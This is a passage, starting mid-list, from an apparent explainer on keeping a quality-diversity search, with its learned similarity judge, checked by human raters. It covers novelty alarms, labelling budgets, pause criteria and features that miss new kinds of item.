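2. Software raises an alarm when an item is unusually far from everything that people have judged. It should measure this distance with the full list of features, since the two numbers that define the grid may omit whatever is new. Disagreement among several similarity models is another useful signal. If ordinary items set off the alarm one time in 1,000, there will be 1,000 false alarms an hour, so the software groups similar alarms and shows raters a few items from each group.

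3. Raters first decide whether a group is worth keeping at all. Random noise is also far from everything else, as the patterns in the rebuilt Picbreeder were. If several raters find an item meaningless, the team adds it to the judge's training data as an example to reject.

4. For each group worth keeping, raters make 100 similarity judgements that compare its members with familiar items. The team tests the current model on these answers before training on any of them. If the model agrees with raters about as often as they agree with each other, the group needs no more labels. If it is close to 50%, the model doesn't understand the new kind, and the team trains on the answers and tests it again on fresh ones.

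5. Until a group passes that test, the search keeps its items in a separate store and doesn't build on them. It can carry on elsewhere in the grid, so one surprising discovery doesn't stop everything.

6. The team pauses the whole search if the model's accuracy on the random sample falls by five points, or if the queue of new groups grows longer than raters can clear in a few hours. With 1,500 judgements an hour set aside for new groups, they can clear 15 an hour. If the search regularly finds 30, the team has to halve its speed, double the number of raters or accept that nobody has checked half of the new kinds.

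7. The remaining 500 judgements go to the items with the highest quality scores, where flaws in the scoring are most likely to show.

8. After each update, the software sorts the archive into a new grid. It should also bring back solutions that the old grid discarded, so the search has to save them. In the arm experiment, this would have given the updated method a chance to recover much of the gap between 56.4 and 72.5.

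The alarms can't detect a difference that the features don't record. If the features of a building design describe its shape but not its materials, a design in a new material won't set off an alarm. Only the random sample can catch it, so raters need a way to say that two items differ in something the question didn't ask about. When several raters report the same unrecorded difference, the team has to change the features, and raters may need to repeat old judgements they made without seeing that difference.
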